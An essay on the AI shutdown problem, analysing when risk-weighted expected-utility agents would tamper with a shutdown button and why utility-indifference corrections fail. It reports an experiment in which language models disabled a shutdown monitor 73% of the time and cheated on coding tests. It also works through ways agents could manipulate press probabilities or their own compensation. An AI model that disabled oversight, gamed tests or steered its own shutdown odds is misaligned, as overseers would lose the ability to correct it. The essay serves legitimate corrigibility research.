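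V(q) = 50·r(0.6 + 0.4q) + 50·r(0.6 − 0.6q).

| Press probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 60 | 59 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| r(p) = p² | 36 | 35.06 | 34.74 | 36.5 | 50 |
| r(p) = √p | 77.5 | 76.7 | 74.8 | 72.1 | 50 |

With r(p) = p², V(q) is 36 − 12q + 26q². This falls from 36 at q = 0 to a low of about 34.6 at q = 0.23, then rises, passing 36 again at about q = 0.46 and reaching 50 at q = 1. An agent that can reduce the chance of a press to zero will therefore choose Cause only if it can raise that chance above about 0.46. Otherwise it chooses Prevent, even though this gives it a smaller chance of the branch it prefers. This violates Better Chances, a condition of Thornley's first theorem.

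A footnote in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (Chew, Epstein and Segal, 1991) helps to explain the dip. It implies that an agent with r(p) = p² values a lottery at the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws from it. The worse draw reaches a given level only if both draws do, and the probability of that is p². So we can imagine playing out the whole situation twice and keeping the worse result. If nobody presses the button either time, the worse of the agent's two attempts at the job is worth 36 on average. If people press it both times, the result is 50. If they press it once, the agent keeps the worse of a sure 50 and a single attempt at the job, and that result is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 on average. This last case is the worst of the three, and its probability, 2q(1 − q), is highest when q is 0.5.

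The same calculation works for any two lotteries when r(p) = p². V(q) equals the probability-weighted average of the values of running and shutdown, minus a penalty of D·q(1 − q), where D is the integral of (K(x) − S(x))². In the example, D is 50 × 0.4² + 50 × 0.6² = 26, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 6.5 when the probability of a press is 1/2. The penalty depends on how much the two lotteries' distributions differ, so it can be large even when the agent values the lotteries equally.

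### A risk-avoidant agent never prefers Leave

The dip doesn't depend on the particular numbers or on squaring. At each utility level x, the agent's chance of reaching x changes linearly as q goes from 0 to 1. If r is convex, then r of that chance is a convex function of q. Adding convex functions over all the levels gives another convex function, so V is convex. By the same argument, V is concave if r is concave, and linear for an EU maximizer. If r is strictly convex and K and S differ over some range of utilities, V is strictly convex.

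Leave's press probability g lies between f and h, so we can write it as a weighted average, g = t·f + (1 − t)·h, for some t strictly between 0 and 1. Strict convexity then gives

V(g) < t·V(f) + (1 − t)·V(h).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the values of Prevent and Cause, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. At least one kind of tampering is therefore better than Leave, whatever f, g and h are, as long as tampering doesn't itself lower the agent's utility and the agent can both raise and lower the probability of a press.

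This result is worse for a designer than the one for EU maximizers. An EU maximizer is indifferent to its button if running and shutdown have the same expected utility, so the designer has only one equation to satisfy. A strictly risk-avoidant agent is indifferent only if running and shutdown give the same chance of reaching each level of utility. Compensating the agent so that it values shutdown exactly as much as running would therefore not be enough to make it indifferent to the button.

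The result doesn't determine which way the agent will tamper. That depends on f, g and h as well as on the lotteries, so an operator who knew only whether the agent preferred shutdown or running couldn't always predict what it would do. Small changes are easier to predict. In the database example, the agent values its situation least when the press probability is 0.23, so it gains from lowering the probability slightly if it starts below that and from raising it slightly if it starts above.

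When running either succeeds or fails and shutdown gives something in between, as in this example, the curvature of a smooth r hardly matters if operators almost never press the button. Raising the press probability from 0 to a tiny amount e adds 0.4e to the chance of getting at least 50 and takes 0.6e from the chance of getting 100. Both chances start at 0.6, where a smooth r has a single slope, so the agent compares a gain proportional to 0.4 × 50 = 20 with a loss proportional to 0.6 × 50 = 30, just as an EU maximizer does. Any agent with a smooth r, however risk-avoidant, therefore wants to remove a sufficiently small chance of a press here, even if it would choose a certain shutdown over certain running.

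### Treating the button and the job as one gamble

These results assume that the agent treats the situation as a single lottery over final outcomes, which economists call the reduction of compound lotteries. An agent could instead value each branch first, then apply its risk function to the probability of a press alone. With r(p) = p², it would value running at 36 and shutdown at 50, and its overall value at press probability q would be 36 + 14q². This increases with q, so the agent would always choose Cause.

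Chew and colleagues point out that people may well distinguish a two-stage lottery from a single lottery with the same final probabilities, because the first stage adds uncertainty. Buchak's theory applies to whole acts, so an agent that follows it in a single choice reduces the two stages to one. But if an engineer built an agent that estimated the value of each branch separately and then passed those estimates to a risk-weighted chooser, the agent would distinguish the two lotteries, and the engineer might not notice.

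A dip can also occur without risk weighting, if the agent must prepare for a press before knowing whether one will come. Suppose an EU maximizer must choose between two ways of working. One is worth 100 if it keeps running and 0 if people shut it down. The other, in which it prepares the work for handover, is worth 60 if it keeps running and 90 if people shut it down. With press probability q, the agent's expected utility is the larger of 100 − 100q and 60 + 30q. This falls from 100 to about 69 at q = 0.31 and then rises to 90. The agent dislikes intermediate press probabilities because it can't prepare well for both outcomes. If a developer saw an agent push its press probability towards the nearer extreme, this would be one explanation to rule out before concluding that the agent had a convex r.

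### Risk-inclined agents and a preferred press probability

A strictly concave r turns the curve over. V now has a single highest point, which may be at 0, at 1 or somewhere in between. In the database example it is at 0, so the agent with r(p) = √p always chooses Prevent. But suppose the job is harder and succeeds only 40% of the time. Running is then worth about 63.2 to this agent, which is still more than the 50 from shutdown, and

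V(q) = 50·√(0.4 + 0.6q) + 50·√(0.4 − 0.4q).

This is highest, at about 64.5, when q = 1/3. A one-in-three chance of a press leaves the agent a fair chance of the full 100 and makes it more likely to end with at least 50, and a risk-inclined agent values that combination above either branch by itself. It therefore moves the press probability towards 1/3 from either side. If g is 0.1 and the agent can move to 0 or 0.3, it chooses Cause. If g is 0.6 and it can move to 0.3 or 0.9, it chooses Prevent.

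Leave is best only if g is worth more to the agent than both alternatives. With g at 0.3 and alternatives of 0.1 and 0.5, the values are 64.54 for Leave, 63.91 for Prevent and 64.19 for Cause, so the agent doesn't touch the button. This is an exception to the pattern so far, since the agent strictly prefers Leave even with no penalty for tampering. It is no use to a designer, though, because it depends on the humans' current willingness to press happening to suit the agent. If they became more willing to press, or if the agent found a finer way to adjust the odds, it would start to tamper.

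An agent like this has what economists call a preference for randomization. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that people have it too, because they sometimes choose differently when they face the same decision again, which may reflect a liking for mixtures. (The "convex preference" of the title is a preference for mixtures, so within REU it goes with a concave r.)

### Betweenness and aversion to mixtures

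Decision theorists had studied this behaviour for years as a question about probability mixtures, though not in connection with shutdown buttons. A mixture of two lotteries gives the agent one of them with some probability and the other otherwise. Leave, Prevent and Cause are mixtures of the running and shutdown lotteries with different probabilities.

The axiom at issue is betweenness. Blavatskyy and Feri explain in *Violations of Betweenness and Choice Shifts in Groups* that, under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B must rank any mixture of the two no better than A and no worse than B. If A and B are equally good, every mixture of them is equally good too. Betweenness is weaker than Independence, the axiom for lotteries that Buchak's theory gives up, and some theories satisfy betweenness while still allowing Allais's choices. EU maximizers satisfy both axioms. The agent with r(p) =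 p² violates betweenness in the database example because it values running at 36, shutdown at 50, and the mixture with a 30% chance of shutdown at 34.74, which is less than either.

An agent can violate betweenness by ranking a mixture below both of its parts (an aversion to mixtures) or above both (a liking for them). In *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, Wakker (1994) proves that an agent with a strictly increasing risk function r never strictly prefers a mixture to the better of its parts, whatever the lotteries, if and only if r is convex. The agent never ranks a mixture below the worse part if and only if r is concave. Betweenness requires both, and only a straight line is both convex and concave. So r(p) = p, which is expected utility, is the only strictly increasing risk function that satisfies betweenness for all lotteries.

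A convex r implies an aversion to mixtures, a result Wakker credits to an earlier paper by Chew. The converse was new in 1994 and is much harder to prove. It implies that if r is not convex everywhere, the agent strictly prefers some mixture of two lotteries to either lottery alone. If one is the running lottery and the other is the shutdown lottery, and Leave gives the mixture while Prevent makes running certain and Cause makes shutdown certain, then the agent strictly prefers Leave. So an agent that never strictly prefers costless Leave in any situation of this kind must have a convex r.

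Wakker also gives a way to detect the aversion from an agent's choices. The agent is offered either a fair coin toss between the two lotteries or a sure outcome whose utility is halfway between their values. In the database example, the agent with r(p) = p² values the lotteries at 36 and 50, so its sure outcome is worth 43. It values the coin toss at 36.5 and therefore takes the sure outcome. An EU maximizer is indifferent, as both options are worth 55 to it. The agent with r(p) = √p values the sure outcome at about 63.7 and the toss at about 72.1, so it prefers the toss, which determines whether people press its button.

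Wakker assumed that r is strictly increasing. Wang and Wu (2024), in *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions*, dropped that assumption and found every r that makes an agent averse to mixtures, in the weak sense that it never strictly prefers a mixture of two lotteries to the better one. They are the convex functions and one other family. An agent with a function from this second family values a lottery at a weighted average of its worst outcome and one of its quantiles, such as the median. These functions are flat except for jumps, so a change in probability often doesn't affect how the agent values a lottery.

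Some of these rules satisfy betweenness too. Wang and Wu's complete list of those that do contains expected utility, the quantiles, and weighted averages of a lottery's best and worst outcomes. An agent that maximizes its median outcome would value the database situation at 100 as long as the chance of getting 100 is above a half, which means a press probability below one in six. If the press probability is above one in six, its median is 50. So it is indifferent between a 1% and a 15% chance of a press, and would leave its button alone if lowering that chance meant giving up anything. But it would give up a lot to bring the press probability from 20% down to 15%. It would also be a poor worker, because it is indifferent between a plan that succeeds 55% of the time and one that succeeds 95% of the time.

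All of these characterizations need at least three outcomes that the agent ranks differently. Wang and Wu show that with only two, every increasing r passes the test for aversion to mixtures, and it also passes the test for liking them. This is why the dip never appeared when running was worth exactly 100 and shutdown exactly 0. The database example adds a third outcome.

### Committees and human risk functions

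Blavatskyy and Feri study a group voting problem with nearly the same structure as the button. A voter chooses between a safe lottery and a risky one, but the vote decides the matter only some of the time, and otherwise the rest of the group decides. A vote for the safe lottery therefore only raises its probability, just as Cause only raises the probability of shutdown. If a voter is averse to mixtures and would be indifferent between the two lotteries when choosing alone, they go along with the group. They vote for the risky lottery if the others are likely enough to choose it and for the safe one if they aren't. The agent with r(p) = p² behaves the same way when it can make only small changes to its press probability.

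In experiments, people violate betweenness in both directions. In one study that Chew and colleagues cite, 45% of responses violated it, and 59% of those violations favored mixtures. Blavatskyy and Feri describe a more specific pattern, in which people tend to like mixtures that are mostly the safer lottery and dislike mixtures that are mostly the riskier one. This pattern can arise from a risk function that is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between, as human risk functions usually are.

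Their own illustration shows how such a function could affect an agent with a shutdown button. The risky lottery gives an 80% chance of 100, the safe one gives a 95% chance of about 76.6, and both give nothing otherwise. With a risk function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices, each lottery is worth about 60.7. Suppose the agent faces the risky lottery if it keeps running and the safe one if it is shut down. V is then about 60.3 at a press probability of 0.1 and about 62.5 at 0.9. If the agent can make running or shutdown certain, and so get a value of about 60.7, it tampers at 0.1 but prefers Leave at 0.9. An agent that had learned human attitudes to risk might therefore be averse to some press probabilities and attracted to others, even with the same two lotteries.

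A liking for mixtures at least sometimes makes Leave the best option. But Chew and colleagues note that in rank-dependent theories such as REU, an agent can't strictly like mixtures if it is cautious, meaning that it dislikes every change that spreads out a lottery's payoffs without raising their average. They developed a broader class of theories partly to separate the two attitudes. One of these theories values a lottery by multiplying two different expected utilities. If both utility functions are positive, increasing and concave, an agent that follows this rule is cautious and never ranks a mixture below the worse of its parts. But it could still have a preferred press probability, and it would then steer towards that probability as the risk-inclined agent does.

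### When tampering costs something, and when one lottery dominates

The proof that Leave is never best for a risk-avoidant agent doesn't establish how much the agent gains by tampering, and the gain can be very small. Suppose the agent in the original database example starts at the bottom of the dip and can move the press probability by 0.1 in either direction. Either move gains it 26 × 0.1² = 0.26. The gain from this starting point is proportional to the square of the change, so a move of 0.01 gains only 0.0026.

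Now suppose tampering lowers the agent's utility by 0.5 whatever happens afterwards. The risk-avoidant agent then chooses Leave whenever the press probability starts between about 0.18 and 0.28. An EU maximizer still tampers, because it gains 1 by lowering the press probability by 0.1, wherever it starts. The risk-avoidant agent is therefore safer in this range, but this advantage disappears if the agent becomes more powerful. If the press probability is 0.1 and the risk-avoidant agent can make a press certain, it gains 14.94 by doing so, while the EU maximizer gains only 1 by removing the chance of a press.

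The proof also requires that the agent can move the press probability in both directions. Suppose the probability starts at 0.3 and the agent can only lower it. Lowering it to 0.2 reduces the agent's value from 34.74 to 34.64, so an agent limited to that change leaves the button alone. But if the agent can lower the probability all the way to 0, its value rises to 36. Blocking one direction can therefore protect the button against small interference, but not against an agent that can disable it completely.

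The agent's direction is again fixed if one lottery stochastically dominates the other. For example, if the agent backs up the records before it starts, even a failed job leaves it with 50. Running is then at least as good as shutdown and sometimes better, so V falls over the whole interval from 0 to 1 and every agent with a strictly increasing r chooses Prevent. In the original example neither lottery dominates, because shutdown is more likely to yield at least 50 but only running can yield more.

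A risk-avoidant agent can therefore want the button pressed only if it thinks running might turn out worse than shutdown. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". For an agent that cares only about fetching the coffee, shutdown is as bad as the worst result of running. Running might turn out better than shutdown but can't turn out worse, so the agent chooses Prevent whatever its attitude to risk.

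An agent can always tamper in the same direction even when neither lottery dominates the other. This happens in the version of the database example where the job succeeds 40% of the time. The agent with r(p) = p² has V(q) = 16 + 8q + 26q², which rises over the whole range of q, so the agent always chooses Cause. For an agent with a convex r, checking the two ends of the curve is enough to tell whether V has a dip. If V falls as q leaves 0 and is rising as q reaches 1, its lowest point lies in between, and the direction in which the agent tampers can depend on the initial press probability and how far the agent can move it.

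## Paying the agent to be indifferent to the button

So far the values of running and shutdown have been fixed. A designer who can write the agent's utility function could instead try to choose them so that the agent doesn't care which it gets. This approach is called utility indifference. Armstrong (2010) introduced it in *Utility indifference* with the example of an AI whose overseer keeps a finger on a detonator. An AI that planned to defect would first want to take control of the detonator or the overseer, but it would have no reason to if it valued being blown up as highly as defecting successfully. Armstrong (2015) adapted the idea in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* to agents whose goals people may want to change.

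The payment is a term in the agent's utility function. It is not money, unlike the wages that Thornley and MacAskill propose, so it can be as large as the designer likes. In the version of Soares and colleagues, the agent gets its normal utility U_N if nobody presses the button. If people press it, the agent gets U_S, which rewards shutting down properly, plus a correction

f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press].

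The first term compensates the agent for what it would have expected from running, and the second cancels what it expects from shutdown itself. If running is worth k and shutdown is worth s, then f = k − s, and the agent's expected utility at press probability q is

q·(s + f) + (1 − q)·k = k.

The probability of a press has dropped out. Soares and colleagues prove that an EU maximizer with this correction won't give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down properly after a press, because f is the same whatever it does next. So does an REU maximizer, because adding a constant to the utility of every outcome raises the REU of every option by that constant. The problem for the REU maximizer arises earlier, while it doesn't yet know whether people will press the button.

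### Equalizing expected utility

Suppose running gives 100 or 0 with equal probability, and shutdown by itself is worth 0. The correction is then 50, so the agent gets 50 for certain if people press the button. It reaches at least 50 with probability (1 + q)/2 and reaches 100 with probability (1 − q)/2. An EU maximizer values this at 50 for every q. With r(p) = p² the value is

50·((1 + q)/2)² + 50·((1 − q)/2)² = 25 + 25q².

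This value rises with q, so the risk-avoidant agent always chooses Cause. With r(p) = √p, the value falls from 70.7 at q = 0 to 50 at q = 1, so the risk-inclined agent always chooses Prevent.

The risk-avoidant agent gains little from making an unlikely press slightly more likely. Raising q from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.25 to the value of its situation, but making a press certain doubles that value, from 25 to 50. Soares and colleagues feared that too large a payment would lead an EU maximizer to provoke a press. Here the agent has an incentive to provoke one even though the payment is exactly what their formula recommends.

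### Equalizing risk-weighted expected utility

An obvious repair is to pay the agent what running is worth to it by its own lights. For r(p) = p² that is 25. Its value at press probability q becomes

25·((1 + q)/2)² + 75·((1 − q)/2)² = 25 − 25q(1 − q).

The agent values certain running and certain shutdown equally, at 25, but at q = 0.5 it values the whole prospect at only 18.75. It would therefore give up as much as 6.25 to remove the uncertainty about whether the button is pressed, and it is indifferent between disabling the button and pressing it.

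For r(p) = √p, the equalizing payment is 70.7. This agent likes uncertainty about whether the button will be pressed. Its value is highest, at about 76.5, when the press probability q is about 0.71, so it will try to raise or lower q to that level. If q starts at 0.1, the agent would give up as much as 4.4 to get there.

| Payment on shutdown | Risk function | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
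|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | r(p) = p (EU) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | r(p) = p² | 25 | 25.25 | 31.25 | 45.25 | 50 |
| 50 | r(p) = √p | 70.7 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 59.9 | 50 |
| 25 | r(p) = p² | 25 | 22.75 | 18.75 | 22.75 | 25 |
| 70.7 | r(p) = √p | 70.7 | 72.1 | 75.9 | 75.5 | 70.7 |

No other fixed payment solves the problem. If the payment is some amount s between 0 and 100, the agent with r(p) = p² has

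V(q) = 25 + (s − 50)q + 25q².

The payment appears only in the middle term, so changing it tilts the curve but can't straighten it. The best fixed payment is 25, which minimizes the most the agent could gain by making a press either certain or impossible. When the press probability is 0.01, that gain is about 0.25, compared with about 0.5 with no payment. For a button that people rarely press, the best fixed payment therefore only halves the incentive to tamper.

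Caution alone doesn't cause this. Suppose Alice and Bob each face their coin flip between $0 and $100 if nobody presses a button, and each get $25 if somebody does, which is what the flip is worth to both of them. Alice, an EU maximizer, is indifferent to the button at every press probability. Bob would pay up to $6.25 at q = 0.5 to settle in advance whether the button will be pressed. A developer who trained an agent to be cautious in Alice's way, as Forethought recommends, could still use a fixed payment.

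### Matching the whole distribution

A payment that does work is another coin flip. If people press the button, the agent gets 100 or 0 with equal probability, just as it would from running. In the notation K(x) and S(x) for the chances that running and shutdown yield at least x, the two functions are now equal, so

(1 − q)·K(x) + q·S(x) = K(x)

at every x. The press probability has dropped out again, this time before the risk function is applied. The agent values its situation at 50, 25 or 70.7, depending on r, and that value is the same for every q. It chooses as if it believed that nobody would press the button, which is how Soares and colleagues show that an EU maximizer behaves under their correction. The designer doesn't need to know r at all.

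The coin flip should be added to the utility of shutting down, not replace it. If a botched shutdown is worth −20 and a proper one 0, the botched one leads to 80 or −20 and the proper one to 100 or 0, so the agent still prefers to shut down properly. The correction is harder to design if the value of shutdown itself depends on luck. Suppose running is worth exactly 50, while shutdown is worth 0 or 60 depending on events outside the agent's control. An independent lottery would only add to that uncertainty. To bring the total to 50 either way, the correction has to be 50 after bad luck and −10 after good luck. It must correct for luck but not for carelessness, or the agent will be compensated for shutting down badly.

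An agent that values each branch separately before it considers the press probability doesn't need the coin flip. With r(p) = p², it values running at 25, so a sure 25 makes it indifferent. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory and maximizes expected reward. Such an agent would stake the factory's whole output on a 25.0001% chance of quadrupling it. Most people would find that unacceptable, and the paper suggests that a more complex agent that disliked unpredictability could be proved corrigible too. That seems right for an agent that applies a risk function at each step of its planning and learns about the press before it learns how the job went, because a sure payment equal to the value of running would be enough. That payment would not be enough for an agent that applies its risk function once, to the whole gamble.

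### What the designer has to know

Utility indifference for an EU maximizer requires one number for each branch, and even that is hard to get right. In Holtman's factory, people eventually press a button to stop production of petrol cars, and the agent can lobby them to press it earlier or later. Without a correction, the agent does not lobby when the reward for an electric car after the press is 2. At 1.5 it lobbies for delay, and at 2.5 for an earlier press. Matching distributions requires the designer to get the chance of every outcome right as well as the average.

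The designer must also take these chances from the agent's model of the world, even if it differs from the true one, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) stress in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. Suppose the designer believes the job has a 50% chance of success and sets the coin flip accordingly, but the agent believes the chance is 60%. To the agent, running stochastically dominates shutdown, so it chooses Prevent whatever its risk function is.

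A rough match may be good enough if tampering involves some loss. Suppose running could yield any amount between 0 and 100, all equally likely. If the payment is a sure 50, the agent with r(p) = p² can gain up to 16.7 by causing a press. If the payment is 25 or 75 with equal probability, it can gain at most 4.2. With ten equally likely payments of 5, 15 and so on up to 95, it can gain at most 0.17.

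The agent itself could do the calculation. Armstrong thought it would be much better at this than people, but that delegating the task was potentially dangerous, especially if the AI was changing itself and its view of the world at the same time. As a safeguard, people with a cruder version of the AI's utility function could check that the two branches still had equal expected utility. This check isn't enough for an REU maximizer, because the payment of 50 passes it and still makes the risk-avoidant agent seek a press.

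### When the agent's beliefs change

Soares and colleagues warn that an agent may start out indifferent and then win the lottery, which gives it a reason to prevent its shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with a casino game that has the same payoffs as the example above. A red box holds $50, and a blue box holds $100 if a covered coin shows heads and nothing if it shows tails. The player gets the red box if somebody presses a button and the blue box otherwise. An expected-value maximizer is indifferent to the button until an attendant uncovers the coin. It then wants the button pressed if the coin shows tails, and wants to stop anyone pressing it if the coin shows heads.

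A matched coin flip has the same weakness if the payment depends on a different coin. Once the agent learns that running will yield 100, it compares a sure 100 with an even chance of 100 or nothing, and every REU maximizer chooses Prevent. The payment therefore has to change as the agent's beliefs change. Armstrong calculates a separate correction for each possible history up to the press, and Holtman has the agent calculate the correction when the press happens. For an REU maximizer, the designer would have to update the payment's whole distribution, not just its average.

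Updating may let the agent manipulate the payment by influencing what it is based on. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent builds a small arm that presses the button if a coin lands tails. Their formula bases the payment only on cases in which the button is not pressed. With the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of those cases, so in the example with payoffs of 100 and 0 the payment rises to 100, and the agent gets 100 however the coin lands. Matching the distribution of outcomes in those same cases gives the same result. Building the arm gains an EU maximizer 50 and the agent with r(p) = √p about 29. Risk avoidance makes the fault worse, since the agent with r(p) = p² gains 75 by replacing a gamble it valued at only 25 with a guaranteed 100.

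Armstrong's separate corrections would help if the agent saw the coin before the arm moved, because the correction after tails would then account for running being worth nothing. But if the arm always presses after tails, there is no case of tails without a press to compare with, and the calculation may involve dividing zero by zero. Partly for this reason, Armstrong preferred to make the AI indifferent to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant.

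The arm gains nothing if the payment is whatever running would have yielded in the same state, which is 0 after tails. Pressing then makes no difference in any state, so the agent is indifferent whatever its risk function and whatever it learns about the coin. Soares and colleagues suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the fault, but left the details to later work. Armstrong and O'Rourke develop one version for a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to people who have them. If the robot earns reward for each drink it correctly serves, it gives everybody a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead base the reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID, which the robot can't influence.

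Applying this to shutdown requires a fact about how the job would have gone. If the outcome depended on a flaw already in the company's records, such a fact exists and engineers might find it. If it depended on chance events that happen only while the agent runs, there may be no such fact, and the designer must again match a distribution. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference* proposes an intermediate method, which groups possible worlds by the utility they would yield by default and applies the correction within each group. This removes the incentive to manipulate in the paper's lottery example, where manipulation scores 0.3 and doing nothing scores 0.325. However, the method still adds up expected utilities, so it would need changing for an agent that weights them by rank.

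Even a perfect match doesn't make the agent prepare for shutdown. Soares and colleagues show that an agent with their correction won't accept any loss to ensure that the machinery it builds will obey a shutdown command, because the correction compensates it for whatever goes wrong after a press. The same is true when the correction matches whole distributions, even if the agent is risk-avoidant, because it has been compensated for the bad outcomes it would otherwise have guarded against.

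### Fixing the reward before the outcome

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2025), a more recent proposal, avoids the gamble over the button altogether. It lets the agent freely refuse shutdown and other updates. The reward for each action is the value the agent predicts the action would have if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. The agent cares only about its immediate reward, which it gets when it selects the action, before anything happens. An REU maximizer with this goal compares known rewards, so its risk function has no effect and it chooses as an EU maximizer would. Any caution about the job itself would have to go into the predictions.

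Hudson tested a version of this on three language models by describing the goal in their prompts. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When their goal was simply to pass the tests, they disabled the monitor 73% of the time. With the transformed goal they did so 1% of the time, though they still cheated about as often. An agent with this goal has no reason to avoid blocking shutdown if doing so has no downside for it, so Hudson advises designers to make sure that interfering with the update channel always has at least a slight downside for the agent.

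## Which impossibility theorems still apply

Thornley's three theorems about the shutdown problem don't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. They assume weaker conditions on its preferences, which Thornley uses as a guide to solutions. To be sure that an agent will leave its button alone, we must be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. REU agents violate some of them. The table summarizes each condition and shows whether it holds for an agent whose r is strictly increasing but isn't r(p) = p. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions.

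| Condition | Theorems | Short version | Does an REU agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | 1, 2, 3 | The preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available | Yes |
| Transitivity | 1, 2, 3 | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Yes |
| Completeness | 2, 3 | The agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them | Yes |
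| Backward Induction | 1 | The agent predicts its next choice and evaluates its present options accordingly | Only if it is sophisticated |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | 1 | The agent doesn't care about tampering in itself | Depends on its utilities |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | 1 | Moving probability between equally good parts of a lottery makes no difference | For single outcomes, but not for lotteries in general |
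| Better Chances | 1 | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one | For single outcomes, but not for lotteries in general |
| Pareto Indifference | 3 | Only the utility at each step and the time of the press matter | Depends on its utilities |
| Patience | 3 | The agent accepts less now for enough more later | Depends on its utilities |

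The first three conditions hold because REU assigns each lottery a single number that depends only on that lottery's outcomes and probabilities. Backward Induction describes sophisticated choice. A naive agent may count on later choices that it won't in fact make, and a resolute agent follows its original plan. Thornley doubts that an agent could be useful without Backward Induction, arguing that it wouldn't think even one step ahead. That seems hasty, because naive and resolute agents do think ahead.

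Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation concerns the agent's utilities, so the risk function r doesn't affect it. A developer could try to train an agent to dislike tampering for its own sake, but Thornley argues that nobody could be confident in the result. An agent that has learned not to block access to the button might still build a decoy or talk people out of pressing the real one, and an unusually good opportunity might outweigh its aversion.

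Risk avoidance makes this second problem worse when people rarely press the button. An aversion to tampering works like the loss c in the earlier calculations, so a risk-avoidant agent needs a stronger aversion than an EU maximizer does to leave a small chance of a press in place.

### Where the First Theorem's proof fails

An agent that meets all six conditions of the First Theorem chooses Prevent if it prefers running to shutdown and Cause if it prefers the reverse. Thornley's proof has two main steps. The first establishes that running is equally good whichever option leads to it, and that the same holds for shutdown. The second uses Better Chances to show that an agent that prefers one of the two branches also prefers to make that branch more likely.

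The first step relies on Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, which REU agents can violate. In the example where running pays 100 or 0 with equal probability and shutdown pays 25, the agent with r(p) = p² is indifferent between running for certain and shutting down for certain, but it values a 10% chance of a press at 22.75 and a 50% chance at 18.75. This violation doesn't affect the proof, which uses the condition only to exchange trajectories that have the same utility. Such an exchange doesn't change the probability of any utility level, so every REU agent is indifferent to it.

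Only the second step fails. Better Chances implies betweenness, so every REU agent other than an EU maximizer violates Better Chances for some pair of lotteries. Thornley writes that Better Chances seems to be "a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty". That is hard to dispute when X and Y are single outcomes, or when X stochastically dominates Y, and REU agents satisfy Better Chances in those cases. For other lotteries, the condition rules out agents that dislike being unsure which of two gambles they will face. Such agents may be unusual, but they can still act sensibly.

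The proof therefore covers REU agents only when each branch has a single known outcome or one branch dominates the other. The theorem's conclusion can also be false for REU agents, since a risk-avoidant agent in the database example sometimes chooses Prevent even though it prefers shutdown. But an agent that violates one of the theorem's conditions may still tamper, because the violation only removes one proof that it will. A strictly risk-avoidant agent that can move the press probability in both directions at no loss still never prefers Leave, even when it is indifferent between running and shutdown, where the First Theorem implies nothing.

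### The Second and Third Theorems

The Second Theorem is about how rarely an agent can lack a preference between running and shutdown. If the agent has no preference between X and Y, then any option ranked above X is also ranked above Y, and any option ranked below X is also ranked below Y. This holds for an REU agent because it lacks a preference between two options only when it assigns them equal values.

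Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. Each of its trajectories is either short or long and contains between zero and five facts. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer among trajectories of the same length. A short trajectory can be paired with a long one in 36 ways, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, an REU agent that knows which two trajectories it faces will tamper, because shifting probability towards the one it prefers gives it a gamble that stochastically dominates the original. The First and Second Theorems together therefore still give Thornley's conclusion when the trajectories are known, without assuming Better Chances in general.

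The Third Theorem concerns what an agent will give up to avoid or cause shutdown. Suppose the agent is patient enough to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, and that it prefers staying on to being shut down. It then also prefers staying on with the early loss and the later gain to being shut down without the loss, so it is willing to bear the early loss to avoid shutdown. If it prefers shutdown, a parallel argument shows that it will give something up early to bring shutdown about. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

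In Thornley's illustration, the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If a shutdown after the first step would leave it with 50, it will give up all 50 to prevent the shutdown and discover 101 afterwards. The argument compares trajectories the agent is certain to get, so the only probabilities are 0 and 1, and every risk function r has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The theorem therefore applies to REU agents unchanged. More patient agents are more useful, but they will also give up more to control the button, whatever their attitude to risk.

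The risk function matters again if tampering might fail and leave the agent with nothing. With utility equal to the number of facts, an EU maximizer tampers if its chance of success is above 49.5%. The threshold is 70.4% for an agent with r(p) = p² and 24.5% for one with r(p) = √p. Risk avoidance therefore raises the threshold, but an agent that is good enough at tampering will still try.

### Northland and Southland

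*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023) shows that two other attractive requirements conflict. An agent satisfies "sane pure bets" if it prefers the action with higher expected utility whenever two actions give an event the same probability. It satisfies "weak indifference" if it prefers an action that is better both when the event happens and when it doesn't. An agent that satisfied weak indifference would never give up utility just to change the event's probability, which is what a designer wants if the event is a press of the shutdown button.

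The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland, which exactly one of them will win. An agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier will probably persuade the king he visits to surrender, so that country has only a 10% chance of winning. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. In the table, the first letter is the courier's destination and the second is the side the agent bets on.

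| Action | If Northland wins | If Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | EU | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| NS | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| SS | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| SN | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.71 |

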